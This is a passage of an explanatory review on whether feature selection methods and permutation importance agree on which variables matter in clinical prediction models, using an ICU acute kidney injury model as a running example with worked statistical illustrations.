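# Whether feature selection and permutation importance agree on which variables matter in clinical prediction

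## Clinical prediction models and what it means for a variable to matter

A clinical prediction model combines several facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Well-known examples are the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures. Researchers now build many such models with machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) points out that these models often have no simple equation, and that sometimes it is unclear even which variables they use. Many papers therefore also state which variables matter most.

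Two families of methods can identify which variables matter. Feature selection determines which variables the model may use, either before or during fitting. Permutation importance measures how much worse a fitted model predicts after one variable's values are shuffled among the patients. The two can produce different lists of variables for the same patients. Whether that is a problem depends largely on what "matter" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

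### A model for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, occurs in about half of intensive care stays, and doctors often recognise it late. *AI Models for Predicting Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) and Post-AKI Mortality*, a systematic review, covers 219 studies and 7.3 million patients. The running example here is a recent model from *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026). Every six hours, the model uses the last 12 hours of a patient's record to estimate the probability that the injury will begin in a 24-hour window starting two hours later. The two-hour gap is meant to keep signs of the injury itself out of the inputs.

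A model's input variables are called predictors ("features" in machine learning). Here they include age, weight, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, urine output, drugs, and blood tests such as creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Many are trends rather than single readings, such as the slope of creatinine over 72 hours. The outcome is the event the model predicts. Hourani and colleagues define it by the standard international criteria, which are based on a rise in creatinine, a fall in urine output, or the start of treatment that replaces kidney function. Creatinine and urine output are therefore both predictors and part of the outcome's definition, so it is not very surprising that urine output ranks near the top in importance.

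Researchers fit a model on training data from one set of patients, then measure how well it works on test data from other patients. They trained the kidney model on 51,833 intensive care stays and tested it separately on 3,346 stays from 2020 to 2022 at a Boston hospital whose earlier patients were in the training data, and on 2,993 stays from seven hospitals in the Northeastern United States.

The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The kidney model's AUC was 0.88 in cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest), 0.84 on the later patients and 0.82 in the Northeastern hospitals.

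The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with an ovarian cancer model whose AUC is 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division destroys calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of cardiac surgery patients, the kidney-injury model had a higher AUC in an outside hospital population than in its own test set (0.764 against 0.659) but still overestimated the risk there.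 If a researcher measures permutation importance as lost AUC, the score therefore reflects only how much permuting a variable worsens the ordering of patients, not how it affects calibration.

### Rankings, selected sets and SHAP

A selected set lists the predictors to keep, while a ranking puts predictors in order without specifying how many to keep. Two methods may select the same ten predictors but order them quite differently, or share a top three and disagree about everything below it, so any comparison must first specify whether it is comparing sets or rankings. A cut-off turns a ranking into a set. For example, Hourani and colleagues ranked their candidate predictors, kept 61, refitted the model and found almost no loss of performance.

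The ranking they used came from SHAP, which needs a short explanation because clinical studies use it so often, and because it frequently stands in as the comparator when researchers check one method against another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, and used it to divide a single prediction among the predictors. The shares add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with unrelated predictors the formula is simple:

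share of predictor *j* = coefficient of *j* × (patient's value of *j* − average value of *j*)

If each extra mg/dL of creatinine adds 10 percentage points of risk and the average creatinine is 1.0, creatinine's share is +8 points for a patient at 1.8 and −3 points for a patient at 0.7. In more complicated models, the share depends on the order in which the predictors enter the calculation, so SHAP averages over all orders. To rank predictors for a whole group, researchers drop the minus signs and average the shares over patients.

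SHAP divides each prediction among the predictors without using patients' actual outcomes. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from performance-based methods for this reason. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, the predictor behind it still receives large shares. Permutation importance compares predictions with actual outcomes before and after shuffling a predictor's values, so a predictor that changes the predictions without improving them will not normally score well.

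Feature selection and SHAP are both routine in clinical prediction. Among 47 studies of models for kidney injury in intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found 33 that used an interpretation tool, mainly SHAP. The most common ways of selecting predictors were expert judgement and LASSO, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to zero. In sepsis, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found some form of explanation in 64 of 75 studies. Papers often use both selection and SHAP. Gu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury*, narrowed down their predictors with three selection methods, fitted seven types of model, and then applied SHAP to the best one. Such a paper gives two accounts of which variables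 matter, but SHAP can rank only the predictors that were selected.

### Four meanings of "this variable matters"

Saying that a variable matters can mean that it is associated with the outcome on its own, that it adds information beyond the other predictors, that a particular fitted model's predictions depend on it, or that changing it would change the outcome. A phrase like "key driver of risk" can mean any of these.

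A variable is associated with an outcome on its own if knowing that variable, and nothing else, improves the prediction of the outcome. Blood urea nitrogen (another waste product that the kidneys clear) meets this definition because patients with high levels develop kidney injury more often than patients with low levels. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers in a panel are associated with a disease. The doctor can find out with simple correlation or with many of the filter methods that score predictors before any model is built.

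The same doctor may also want to know which biomarkers she could stop measuring without losing accuracy. That depends on how much information each one adds to the others, and a biomarker strongly associated with the outcome may add none. For example, estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a standard measure of kidney function, is strongly associated with kidney trouble. But laboratories usually calculate it from creatinine, age and sex, so it adds no information to a model that already has those three.

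A variable can also add information without being associated with the outcome on its own. Suppose a transplant complication occurred exactly when donor and recipient differed in some marker that half the population carries. Neither person's marker would predict the complication alone, but the two together would predict it perfectly. This example adapts one that Ewald and colleagues use to prove that added information does not imply association. The converse also fails, as a redundant variable like eGFR shows. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can give insight into both association and added information at once.

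Reliance is a property of a model, and only indirectly of the disease. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" for this reason. They define it as a ratio:

model reliance = expected error with the variable scrambled ÷ expected error with the variable intact

A value of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the error, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. Two hospitals might have equally accurate kidney models, one based mostly on creatinine and the other on urea nitrogen. Scrambling creatinine would greatly increase the first model's error and barely change the second's, even though creatinine has the same relationship to kidney injury at both hospitals.

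A model can even rely on a variable that has no connection with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical copies of an irrelevant variable and a model that subtracts one from the other. The copies cancel in the intact data. Shuffling one copy breaks the cancellation and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so the variable has positive permutation importance despite carrying no information about the outcome. The example is artificial, but hospital records do contain the same measurement under two names.

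A model's reliance on a variable does not establish that the variable adds information. In the kidney study, a yes/no entry for shock (circulatory failure) was among the top 20 predictors in the 2020–2022 patients but not in the Northeastern ones. Hourani and colleagues suggest that during the pandemic the entry carried information beyond the trend in blood pressure. That may be right, but a SHAP ranking cannot show it. The fitted model was the same in both groups and SHAP values are calculated without using outcomes, so the ranking can only have changed because the mix of patients differed. Testing whether shock added information would require comparing performance with and without it in each group.

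A variable can also matter because it causes the outcome, but strong predictors are not always causes. Intravenous loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, were among the top predictors in the Northeastern hospitals. Doctors give them to patients who already have too much fluid, often because their heart or kidneys are working poorly, so the drugs will predict poor outcomes whether or not they do any harm. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a mortality model in which taking medication predicts death, which is not a reason for patients to stop taking it.

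Of the 47 prediction studies that Ramspek and colleagues reviewed, all from leading journals, 14 made the mistake of interpreting their predictors causally. One, a study of a dementia risk score, described a high body mass index as protective. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) found the mistake more common in a narrow set of tuberculosis research. Of 30 studies with a predictive question or predictive statistics, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed intervening on them.

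The kidney study's discussion also implies causation by describing the leading predictors as modifiable risk factors, though its limitations section says that only a prospective study could confirm causality. Even the trial that Hourani and colleagues have in mind, in which staff act on the model's alerts, would test the alert together with the response to it, so it would not show which predictor, if any, was a cause.

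None of the methods compared here establishes that changing a variable would change the outcome. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, states that such scores do not imply a causal effect. Fisher and colleagues show, however, that for a yes/no variable, such as treated or untreated, model reliance can be written in terms of causal effects. This requires assuming that the other measured variables account for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, which no importance score can check.

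### Who uses the rankings

Some users want to know which tests to run. A model that needs 60 inputs is a burden on a ward, and *Foundations of Feature Selection in Clinical Prediction Modeling* stresses that the predictors have to fit the data clinicians have available at a given moment. In fertility medicine, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* presents its eight selected predictors of live birth as a guide to collecting less data. For these users, a variable matters if it adds information to the others. A clinic that relied on a ranking by association alone could keep both creatinine and eGFR, even though one adds little to the other.

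Developers and hospital staff use variable rankings to check a model before they trust it. An obstetrician can recognise the reasoning behind a pre-eclampsia model that relies on blood pressure and obstetric history. If the model relies on something that staff record only after the diagnosis, there is a leak in the data. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* recommends explanation methods for catching such errors before deployment. For this check, a variable's importance should mean how much the model relies on it, because the check concerns only that model.

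Researchers also use rankings to propose risk factors, the use with the weakest evidence. *Machine learning for the prediction of acute kidney injury post cardiac surgery*, a systematic review, collected the top five predictors from each study's importance ranking and reported the most frequent ones as predictors of kidney injury. These included creatinine, eGFR, age and hypertension. Such a tally partly reflects which variables the original studies included, and creatinine and eGFR are largely the same measurement. The list may be useful as a set of candidates for causal research. However, *Machine learning-based preoperative analytics for the prediction of anastomotic leakage*, a study of bowel surgery, warns that a variable with high importance in its model need not be an independent risk factor.

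Reporting standards do little to help readers tell these uses apart. The TRIPOD+AI checklist of Collins and colleagues includes the reporting of any predictor selection before model building, but none of its 52 sub-items covers how researchers computed an importance ranking or what they take it to mean. Readers usually have to work that out from the method.

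## How filter, wrapper and embedded methods choose variables

A selection method starts from a table with one row per patient, one column per candidate predictor and a column for the outcome, and returns a shorter list of predictors. Filter methods score the predictors before a prediction model is fitted. Wrapper methods fit a model many times on different sets of predictors and keep the set that does best. Embedded methods select predictors while fitting the model. The same statistic, such as a p-value, can be used in more than one family. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* (Hoessly, Frossard and colleagues, 2025) classes selection as a filter when each predictor is tested separately by its p-value in a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability). Removing predictors one at a time from a full logistic regression,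 again by p-value, is a wrapper.

### Filters

The simplest filter tests each predictor separately against the outcome. With the intensive care data described earlier, a researcher would compare urea nitrogen in patients who did and did not develop kidney injury, record the p-value, and do the same for age, blood pressure and the other predictors. A correlation coefficient can replace the p-value. The researcher then keeps either every predictor that passes a threshold or the *k* best predictors.

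The researcher chooses the cutoff for a filter, and the data do little to determine it. With 50,000 intensive care stays, almost any real difference, however small, will pass a p-value threshold of 0.1. Bain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the use of supervised machine learning variable selection methods*, set each filter to keep the top half of the candidates. Each filter therefore kept 43 of the 86 items on a questionnaire about alcohol use, and would have kept 43 even if only five had been informative.

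Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be close to zero when both low and high values are dangerous, as with body temperature in sepsis. Mutual information picks up a relation of any shape:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of predictor value *x* and outcome *y*. If predictor and outcome are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is too. If 50 of 100 patients develop kidney injury, and urea nitrogen is high in 40 of those 50 but in only 10 of the others, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect predictor. For a continuous blood test, researchers first have to group the values or estimate their distribution, and the score depends somewhat on the method they use.

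All of these scores ignore redundancy. Creatinine and eGFR will both score high, and a top-ten list can fill up with versions of the same measurement. The filter called minimum redundancy maximum relevance deals with this by adding predictors one at a time and subtracting each candidate's overlap with those already chosen:

score of *j* = I(Xⱼ; Y) − average of I(Xⱼ; Xₖ) over the predictors *k* already chosen

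Suppose the method has already selected creatinine. If eGFR shares 0.25 bits of information with the outcome and 0.90 with creatinine, it scores 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65. If blood pressure shares 0.08 bits with the outcome and 0.02 with creatinine, it scores 0.06 and is selected next, although it is the weaker predictor on its own. The subtraction can mislead when two predictors share a lot of information unrelated to the outcome, because each may still add something the other lacks.

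Relief, another filter, compares similar patients. It picks a patient at random, finds the most similar patient with the same outcome and the most similar one with the opposite outcome, and adjusts the weight of every predictor:

change in weight of *j* = difference in *j* from the opposite-outcome patient − difference in *j* from the same-outcome patient

After many such draws, the predictors that separate otherwise similar patients have the highest weights. Similarity depends on all the predictors together, so Relief can detect some that matter only in combination, which one-at-a-time tests miss. However, it gives nearly identical predictors similar weights, so it doesn't remove redundant ones. When most predictors are noise, the patient Relief picks as most similar is similar mostly by chance.

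### Wrappers

Hourani and colleagues kept 61 predictors in their kidney model. Those 61 alone form 2⁶¹ possible sets, about two billion billion, so a wrapper has to take shortcuts. Forward selection starts with no predictors and repeatedly adds the one that improves the model most. Backward selection starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the least useful. A common stopping rule is the Akaike information criterion:

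AIC = 2 × number of coefficients − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how probable the model makes the observed outcomes. A lower AIC is better, and removing a predictor with one coefficient lowers the AIC if the log-likelihood falls by less than 1.

Simple forward selection never removes a variable once it has been added. If urea nitrogen is the best single predictor, it goes in first and stays even if creatinine and urine output later make it redundant. Backward selection avoids this problem but has to start by fitting all the predictors at once, which ordinary regression cannot do with more predictors than patients. With both methods, the p-values in the final model are too small because the search has already selected variables that happened to predict well in the same patients.

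Recursive feature elimination is a form of backward selection that uses an importance ranking. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, describe a version based on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each fitted to a random resample of the patients and whose predictions are combined by vote. The procedure fits a forest to all the predictors, discards a fixed share of the least important ones (10% in their study), and repeats both steps with the rest until one predictor remains. It returns the set of predictors with the smallest prediction error, or one with an error close to it.

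This wrapper ranks predictors by permutation importance, so the type of score does not explain any disagreement between the wrapper and a permutation ranking from a random forest. The wrapper refits the model after each round of removals, then chooses among the sets by their prediction error. It can easily remove a predictor that scored fairly well in the full model.

Boruta also relies on permutation importance, but it adds a benchmark for how high a useless predictor can score by luck. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, set out the steps:

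1. Add a shuffled copy of every predictor to the data. The shuffled creatinine column holds the same values as the real one, but they belong to the wrong patients.
2. Fit a random forest to the real and shuffled columns together.
3. Compute each column's permutation importance: shuffle it, record how much accuracy each tree loses, and divide the average loss by its standard deviation across trees.
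4. Compare every real predictor with the best-scoring shuffled copy, which need not be its own.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles. Confirm the predictors that score significantly higher than the best copy, and remove those that score significantly lower.

Boruta may reach its limit on the number of forests with some predictors still undecided. Kursa and Rudnicki show this on a small ozone data set with 12 predictors. When they stopped Boruta after 42 forests, two predictors were still undecided. A run of 48 forests confirmed one of these and rejected the other, bringing the totals to nine confirmed and three rejected.

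Boruta classifies each predictor by relevance but does not remove redundant ones, so a long list of near-copies is a normal result. It can also confirm a predictor that has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does.

### Embedded methods

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood. LASSO subtracts a penalty for their size. Arabi Belaghi, Yurekli and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection*, give the quantity that it maximises, which in plain notation is:

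log-likelihood − λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The βs are the coefficients of the *p* predictors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows by λ for each unit a coefficient moves away from zero. If even a tiny step away from zero would improve the log-likelihood by less than it adds to the penalty, the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the model excludes the predictor. Researchers normally put all predictors on a common scale first, since otherwise the penalty on creatinine would depend on its units.

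Analysts usually choose LASSO's penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation, but the value that predicts best tends to leave some irrelevant predictors in the model. In the simulations in *What is in the model?* (2025), the share of false discoveries fell as samples grew for every method except LASSO tuned by cross-validation. LASSO's share approached zero when the researchers instead chose λ with the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty for each extra predictor increases with sample size.

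Elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squared coefficients:

log-likelihood − λ₁ × (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|) − λ₂ × (β₁² + … + βₚ²)

Elastic net's squared penalty changes how it handles correlated predictors. Suppose a hospital's records contain the same creatinine values under two names, and the model needs a total coefficient of 2 for creatinine. LASSO can give 2 to one copy and 0 to the other, or 1 to each, because the absolute values add up to 2 either way. With near-copies, LASSO often gives the whole coefficient to whichever fits slightly better in the sample and zero to the other. Elastic net also penalises the squares, which add up to 2² + 0² = 4 for the uneven split and 1² + 1² = 2 for the even one, so it keeps both copies.

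LASSO tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, so if it keeps creatinine and drops urea nitrogen, this is weak evidence that urea nitrogen is uninformative. LASSO also cannot keep more predictors than there are patients, which matters much more in genetic studies than in studies of ward patients. Elastic net avoids both problems, but it selects more predictors and often includes more noise.

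### The smallest set or every informative predictor

Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, distinguish two problems that are both called feature selection. The first is to find the smallest set of predictors that gives the best possible prediction. The second is to find every predictor that carries information about the outcome, including redundant ones. Recursive feature elimination addresses the first problem and Boruta the second. LASSO is closer to the first because its penalty favours short lists. Univariate filters don't quite fit either, since they keep redundant predictors and miss those that are informative only in combination with others.

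Nilsson and colleagues prove that finding every informative predictor is much harder than finding just enough of them to predict well. Kursa and Rudnicki explain that one difficulty is interpreting what happens when a predictor is removed. If the model gets worse, the predictor was informative, but if nothing changes, it may have been useless or a near-copy may have taken its place. Boruta needs shuffled copies of the predictors because accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

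Two methods can choose very different sets of predictors without either making a mistake. In an artificial data set called Madelon, five of the 500 predictors determine the outcome apart from some added noise, 15 are combinations of those five, and 480 are pure noise. Boruta confirmed exactly the 20 informative predictors. A method looking for the smallest set could stop at the original five, because the combinations add nothing to them. The Jaccard index, a common measure of agreement between two sets, is the number of predictors in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Here it would be 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

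The five variables are the better choice for a ward that wants to order fewer blood tests. Degenhardt and colleagues argue for the longer list when the aim is to understand a disease, because a minimal set can leave out most of a biological pathway. Low agreement between methods with different goals therefore doesn't mean that either has failed.

The different goals of LASSO and Boruta do not explain every difference between the variables they select. In *Machine learning early risk assessment model for acute kidney injury*, a study of critically ill children, LASSO kept 19 predictors and Boruta kept 24, but only 14 were on both lists. If goals alone explained the difference, Boruta's longer list should have included all of LASSO's predictors, but it left out five.

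### Simulations in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain which predictors are informative in real patient data, so researchers also test selection methods on simulated data, where they decide which predictors are informative.

Degenhardt and colleagues simulated 100 people with 5,000 predictors each. Three hidden variables determined the outcome, and each was represented by a group of correlated predictors, all of which counted as correct. With groups of 10, the methods typically found about 60% of the 30 correct predictors. With groups of 50, Boruta found 79% of the 150 correct predictors, while recursive feature elimination found 7%, or about ten. Vita, which compares each predictor's importance score with the zero and negative scores in the same data, found 62%.

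Yet about ten predictors gave similar prediction errors to more than a hundred, so the 7% mostly reflects a scoring rule that favors selecting redundant predictors. The low stability of recursive feature elimination is a more serious problem. In a further simulation, based on the correlations among 12,592 genes, Degenhardt and colleagues ran each method on pairs of data sets with the same true predictors. The typical overlap between the two lists of selected predictors was zero for recursive feature elimination and ranged from around 70% to nearly 100% for the other methods. Boruta, however, selected four or five predictors on average even when none of the 5,000 was related to the outcome.

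Arabi Belaghi and colleagues compared Boruta, LASSO and elastic net in 36 scenarios, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. The data sets had 50 to 500 patients and 20 to 1,550 predictors, with a correlation of 0.40, 0.75 or 0.95 between neighbouring predictors. With moderate or strong effects, elastic net found nearly all the true predictors in most scenarios but also selected the most noise variables overall. LASSO selected few noise variables but missed more of the true predictors. Boruta performed very well at the highest correlation and much worse at the lowest when there were only 50 patients. With very weak effects, all three methods missed most of the true predictors.

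Correlation helped Boruta in this design, where the true predictors stand next to one another and, at high correlation, each also carries its neighbours' signal. Arabi Belaghi and colleagues suggest much the same explanation and warn against generalising from it. The design also affects the false positives. In the scenarios with ten true and ten noise predictors, which look most like an ordinary clinical data set, even the most distant noise predictor has a correlation of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, with a true one. Boruta selected many of these noise predictors, and more of them as the sample grew. They count as errors here, whereas Degenhardt and colleagues counted correlated stand-ins as correct, and this choice can affect how accurate a method appears.

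Bain and colleagues ran 288 conditions, again with 1,000 data sets each. They varied the number of patients (50 to 1,000), the number of predictors (10 to 100) and the amount of noise. They also included a genetic algorithm, which starts from many random sets of predictors and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. The averages for continuous predictors were:

| Method | Share of predictors kept | Share of kept predictors that were noise |
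|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 13% | 8% |
| Elastic net | 30% | 7% |
| Boruta | 42% | 4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 56% | 28% |

Noise made up none, a third or half of the predictors, depending on the condition, so a random selection would be about 28% noise on average. The genetic algorithm was no better than chance at avoiding noise. Yet it had by far the highest AUC when Bain and colleagues tested each model on a single held-out part of the data, 0.91 against 0.62 for LASSO. In a smaller set of conditions with ten-fold cross-validation, LASSO had the highest AUC for continuous predictors, 0.84, while the filters reached about 0.79 with much less computation. The genetic algorithm's AUC fell by 0.15 between training and test data, against 0.06 for Boruta. A high AUC on one test set is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right predictors.

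Elastic net appears to select fewer false positives in this table than in the results of Arabi Belaghi and colleagues, but the two studies define the false positive rate differently. Suppose a method keeps all 10 true predictors and 25 of 500 noise predictors. Arabi Belaghi and colleagues would report a rate of 5%, because they divide the 25 by all 500 noise predictors, while Bain and colleagues would report 71%, because they divide by the 35 predictors the method kept. The second figure is more useful to a clinician reading a list of supposed risk factors.

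Some of the evidence on random forests is also unfavourable. In *A review and recommendations on variable selection methods in regression models* (2022), tree-based methods were the worst at picking the right predictors in all 18 simulated settings, while LASSO and elastic net predicted well but were not very accurate at selection either. How researchers generate the outcome probably explains some of this. Degenhardt and colleagues used a curved relation and say that it suits random forests, whereas generating outcomes from a regression equation gives regression methods an advantage. This cannot explain everything, because Arabi Belaghi and colleagues also used a regression equation and Boruta still did well.

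Hoessly and colleagues designed their simulation partly to deal with this problem. They plan to take real predictors from 3,395 Swiss kidney transplant recipients and generate outcomes from six models, including logistic regression, LASSO and a random forest. They will then compare 23 selection strategies on samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients. Permutation importance is one of the scores they will use to pick the best 7 or 14 predictors, so the study would test it directly against LASSO, Boruta and backward selection. The protocol appeared in August 2025, but they had not published results by early December 2026.

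## How permutation importance scores a fitted model

Researchers calculate permutation importance on a model they have already fitted. If they shuffle creatinine values, for example, each patient gets someone else's value but keeps their own age, blood pressure and outcome. The model stays the same.

### The algorithm

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced the method for forests of decision trees. The resample used to fit each tree leaves out about a third of the patients. Breiman shuffled one variable among each tree's left-out patients, ran them down that tree and recorded its votes. He then compared the combined votes from all the trees with the true outcomes and reported the percentage rise in misclassified patients. He needed no separate test set because every tree had its own left-out patients. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for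 random forests*, describe a common later version that calculates the loss of accuracy for each tree and averages it over the forest.

Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of the inputs to each tree, so their version also works for a logistic regression or a neural network:

1. Fit the model.
2. Measure its error on a set of patients.
3. Shuffle one predictor's column among those patients.
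4. Predict again and measure the new error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and average the new errors.
6. Put the column back and move on to the next predictor.

The score is then:

permutation importance of *j* = average error with *j* shuffled − error with *j* intact

For a measure such as the AUC, where higher is better, importance is the baseline value minus the value after shuffling. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance divides the error after shuffling by the baseline error instead of subtracting. This doesn't change the ranking of predictors within one model, since they all have the same baseline, but it can change comparisons between models. If shuffling creatinine raises one model's error from 0.10 to 0.15 and another's from 0.20 to 0.25, the differences are equal but the ratios are 1.5 and 1.25.

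Suppose a kidney model calculates the risk in per cent as 40 × creatinine − 20, plus 10 if urine output is low. Of five test patients, A and B develop kidney injury:

| Patient | Kidney injury | Low urine output | Creatinine | Risk | Creatinine, shuffle 1 | Risk | Creatinine, shuffle 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 30% | 0.8 | 22% |
| B | yes | yes | 1.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 70% | 1.2 | 38% |
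| C | no | no | 1.2 | 28% | 0.8 | 12% | 2.0 | 60% |
| D | no | yes | 1.0 | 30% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| E | no | no | 0.8 | 12% | 1.2 | 28% | 1.5 | 40% |

Two patients with kidney injury and three without make six pairs. In the intact data, the model gives the patient with kidney injury the higher risk in all six, so the AUC is 1. After the first shuffle, A falls below D, five pairs are still ranked correctly, and the AUC is 0.83. After the second shuffle, only one pair is ranked correctly (B above D), and the AUC is 0.17. Creatinine's importance is the average of the two drops in AUC, 0.17 and 0.83, which is 0.50.

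Urine output has an importance of exactly zero by this measure, however often one shuffles it. Creatinine alone gives A a predicted risk of 60% and B a risk of 40%, and none of the others can exceed 38%, so shuffling never changes the order of the two groups. It does change the predicted risks. If C, D and E have the low urine output instead of A, B and D, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1) rises from 0.105 to 0.161. Whether urine output matters to this model therefore depends on the performance measure.

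For a linear regression fitted by least squares, shuffling isn't even necessary. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the expected rise in squared error on the training data, which per patient comes to:

2 × (coefficient of *j*)² × variance of *j*

Doubling a coefficient therefore quadruples the importance. In this case permutation importance ranks the predictors in the same order as their standardised coefficients, so it adds no new information about which matter more.

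### How many shuffles, and on which patients

In the five-patient example, a single shuffle would have given either 0.17 or 0.83, depending on chance. This variation is much smaller with thousands of patients, but it can still reorder predictors with similar scores. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles each predictor five times by default, according to Debian's copy of its code, *_permutation_importance.py*.

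Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness of shuffling by giving every patient every other patient's value in turn. An ordinary shuffle sometimes returns a patient's own value, as it did to patient D in the second shuffle, but this method never does. It takes 20 predictions per predictor for five patients and about nine million for 3,000. Splitting the patients in half and swapping values between the halves takes fewer predictions. Neither method reduces the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample of patients.

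The meaning of the score depends on whether it is calculated on the training patients or on new ones. Suppose a model has partly memorised its training patients from their record numbers. Shuffling those numbers in the training data would make its predictions much worse, so the record numbers would look important. In new patients, shuffling them would reduce accuracy little or not at all, because the model couldn't use them to make better predictions there. scikit-learn's *permutation importance* guide therefore recommends held-out data for finding the predictors that help a model generalise.

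Fisher and colleagues prove that researchers can compute permutation importance on the patients used to fit the model if the sample is large enough for the model's complexity. Few clinical researchers could show that their sample meets this condition, so held-out patients are the safer choice. With small samples, researchers can use cross-validation.

### Performance measures for rare outcomes

Breiman used the misclassification rate, which works poorly when few patients have the outcome. Watanabe, Noyama and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison among random forest, logistic regression, and existing clinical risk scores*, followed 7,406 Japanese patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in the J-RHYTHM registry. Over two years, 140 of them (1.9%) had major bleeding. A model that predicts no major bleeding for every patient is right 98.1% of the time. Shuffling any column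 doesn't change its predictions, so every predictor has an importance of zero.

When an outcome is rare, permutation importance based on the error rate can understate how much a predictor matters. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) explain why in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*. A forest trained on a rare outcome classifies nearly everyone as healthy. Shuffling a useful predictor rarely changes a healthy patient's classification, because that takes an unusual combination of values. Most patients with the outcome were already misclassified and stay that way. Among patients with the outcome, only the few whom the forest had classified correctly can become misclassified, and they barely affect an error rate calculated over everyone.

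Janitza and colleagues compared permutation importance based on the error rate with permutation importance based on the AUC, using simulated data with 15 informative predictors and 50 noise predictors. When both outcomes were equally common, the two versions performed about equally well. When only five of 500 patients had the outcome, the AUC version still ranked informative predictors above noise better than chance, but the error-rate version did not. Sample size also mattered. With 1,000 patients, both versions performed well as long as at least 10% had the outcome.

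The AUC helps because it weights patients with and without the outcome equally as groups, however few have the outcome. It also uses the predicted risks directly, without a cut-off that turns them into yes or no. But it cannot make up for a forest that learned little about bleeding because few patients in its training data bled.

Log loss is another option:

log loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

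Suppose a patient who goes on to bleed has a predicted risk of 10%, which falls to 2% when creatinine is shuffled. The patient is misclassified both times, so the error rate doesn't change, but the patient's log loss rises from 2.30 to 3.91. Unlike the AUC, log loss is also sensitive to calibration, so it suits a model whose predicted risk will decide a treatment. The AUC suits a model that only has to pick out the patients at highest risk.

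According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Adele Cutler dropped the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended using the margin instead, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest predicted probability of any other class. For the patient above, the margin falls from −0.80 to −0.96.

Some researchers measure importance as lost accuracy but balance the numbers of cases and controls. La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, used one control for every case, so that always predicting "healthy" would be only 50% accurate. They also matched the controls to the cases by sex and age group. This weakens the association of age and sex with the disease, so their scores for those two predictors would not carry over to unmatched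 patients.

### Refit importance and conditional importance

Permutation importance describes one model's reliance on a predictor, but a ward that wants to stop ordering a blood test could fit a new model without it. Refit importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, measures how much worse that new model would predict. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the definition, in which both errors come from the same test patients:

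refit importance of *j* = error of a model fitted without *j* − error of the model fitted with *j*

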